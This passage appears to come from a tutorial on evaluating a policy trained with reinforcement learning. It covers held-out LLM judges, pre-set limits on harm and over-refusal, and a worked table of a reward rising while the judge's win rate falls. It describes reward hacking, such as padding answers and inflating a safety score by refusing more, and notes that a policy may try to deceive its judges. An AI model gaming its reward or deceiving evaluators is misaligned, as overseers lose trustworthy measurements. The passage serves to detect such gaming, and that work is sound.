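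A team can use different evaluators for training and selection. During training, it watches the reward and cost scores to find bugs and conflicts between the objectives. For selection, an LLM judge from a different model family compares each candidate's answers with the starting model's. A separate grader labels refusals, and a safety classifier that wasn't used as a reward in training marks harmful answers. Three sets of objective weights, with four checkpoints from each, give 12 candidates. The team decides in advance to rule out any that exceed its limits on harm or over-refusal, then keep the remaining one with the highest win rate.

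In the final test, people who labelled none of the training data compare the chosen policy with the starting model on 800 ordinary prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They also check the policy's answers to the other 800 prompts for harm or refusal. At five minutes per comparison and one minute per check, this takes about 80 hours. A panel of other LLM judges can grade the same answers, but it doesn't replace the human result.

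**Define failure in advance.** The policy fails if any of these is true:

- The 95% interval for its human win rate includes 50%. With 800 pairs, the policy needs at least about 53.5% to pass.
- The Wilson interval for harmful compliance extends above 5%. The policy can give at most 11 harmful answers to the 400 harmful prompts.
- The Wilson interval for over-refusal extends above 10%. The policy can refuse at most 28 of the 400 harmless prompts.

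The 5% and 10% limits are only examples. A medical service might need a much lower limit on harm, and a single severe failure could justify stopping a release. The team should also write down which categories it will report separately, so that it can't drop the worst one later.

**When the reward rises and the judge's score does not.** Suppose the selection set gives these results for one run:

| Training step | Training reward | Win rate over starting model | Over-refusal | Average length (tokens) |
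|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 50% | 4% | 220 |
| 400 | 1.1 | 57% | 5% | 250 |
| 800 | 1.9 | 52% | 12% | 390 |

The win rate fell by 5 points between steps 400 and 800, but the margin of error on that difference is about 5.6 points if the two sampling errors are independent. The team should therefore have the judge compare the two checkpoints directly. If the later checkpoint wins only 44% of 600 comparisons, the interval is about 40% to 48%, which is below 50%, so the judge prefers the earlier one.

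The next step is to examine each component of the reward. Here over-refusal more than doubled, so the safety score may have risen because the policy refuses more. Answers also became much longer, so the helpfulness model may reward padding. The team can test both explanations by reading the answers where the reward rose most but the judge preferred the earlier version.

The judge could be wrong, for example if it penalizes longer answers that contain useful detail. To find out, people compare about 100 of the disputed pairs without knowing which checkpoint wrote which answer. If they mostly agree with the judge, the reward needs fixing, and vice versa. These pairs can help explain the disagreement, but they can't show which checkpoint is better overall, because they include only cases where the scores disagreed.

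In a similar comparison, *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) called a model "hacked" if its score rose under the reward model that had labelled its training data but fell under GPT-4. A flat score from the second judge would not count as hacking under this rule, but it would not support a claim of improvement either. In the example, the team should go back to step 400 or repair the reward and train again. If the team added the selection judge to the reward, it would need a new judge for selection.

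### What to pay for first

The most important step is to set aside the sealed prompts before training, which takes almost no effort. The team can't do this afterwards, because every labelled prompt will have been used in training or selection.

Next, someone should read about 100 randomly chosen answers. If a problem affects 3% of answers, a sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one example. A reader would quickly notice a policy that refuses everything, guesses in a few words or tries to deceive its judges. Any of these policies could have a high training reward, and a separate LLM judge might miss the deception.

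The next step is a paired safety test, in which an inexpensive grader can detect refusals and people can check the answers that may be harmful. The team should then pay for blind human comparisons on about 200 prompts, which is enough to detect a large improvement, such as a 60% win rate. If the result is promising, the team can repeat the test with 800 new prompts.

A larger panel of LLM judges can wait because its members may share the first judge's errors. Adversarial testing can also wait for a small research model that nobody outside the team will use. If people outside the team will use the model, or it can take actions on a computer, the team should do adversarial testing before trying to measure the win rate more precisely.
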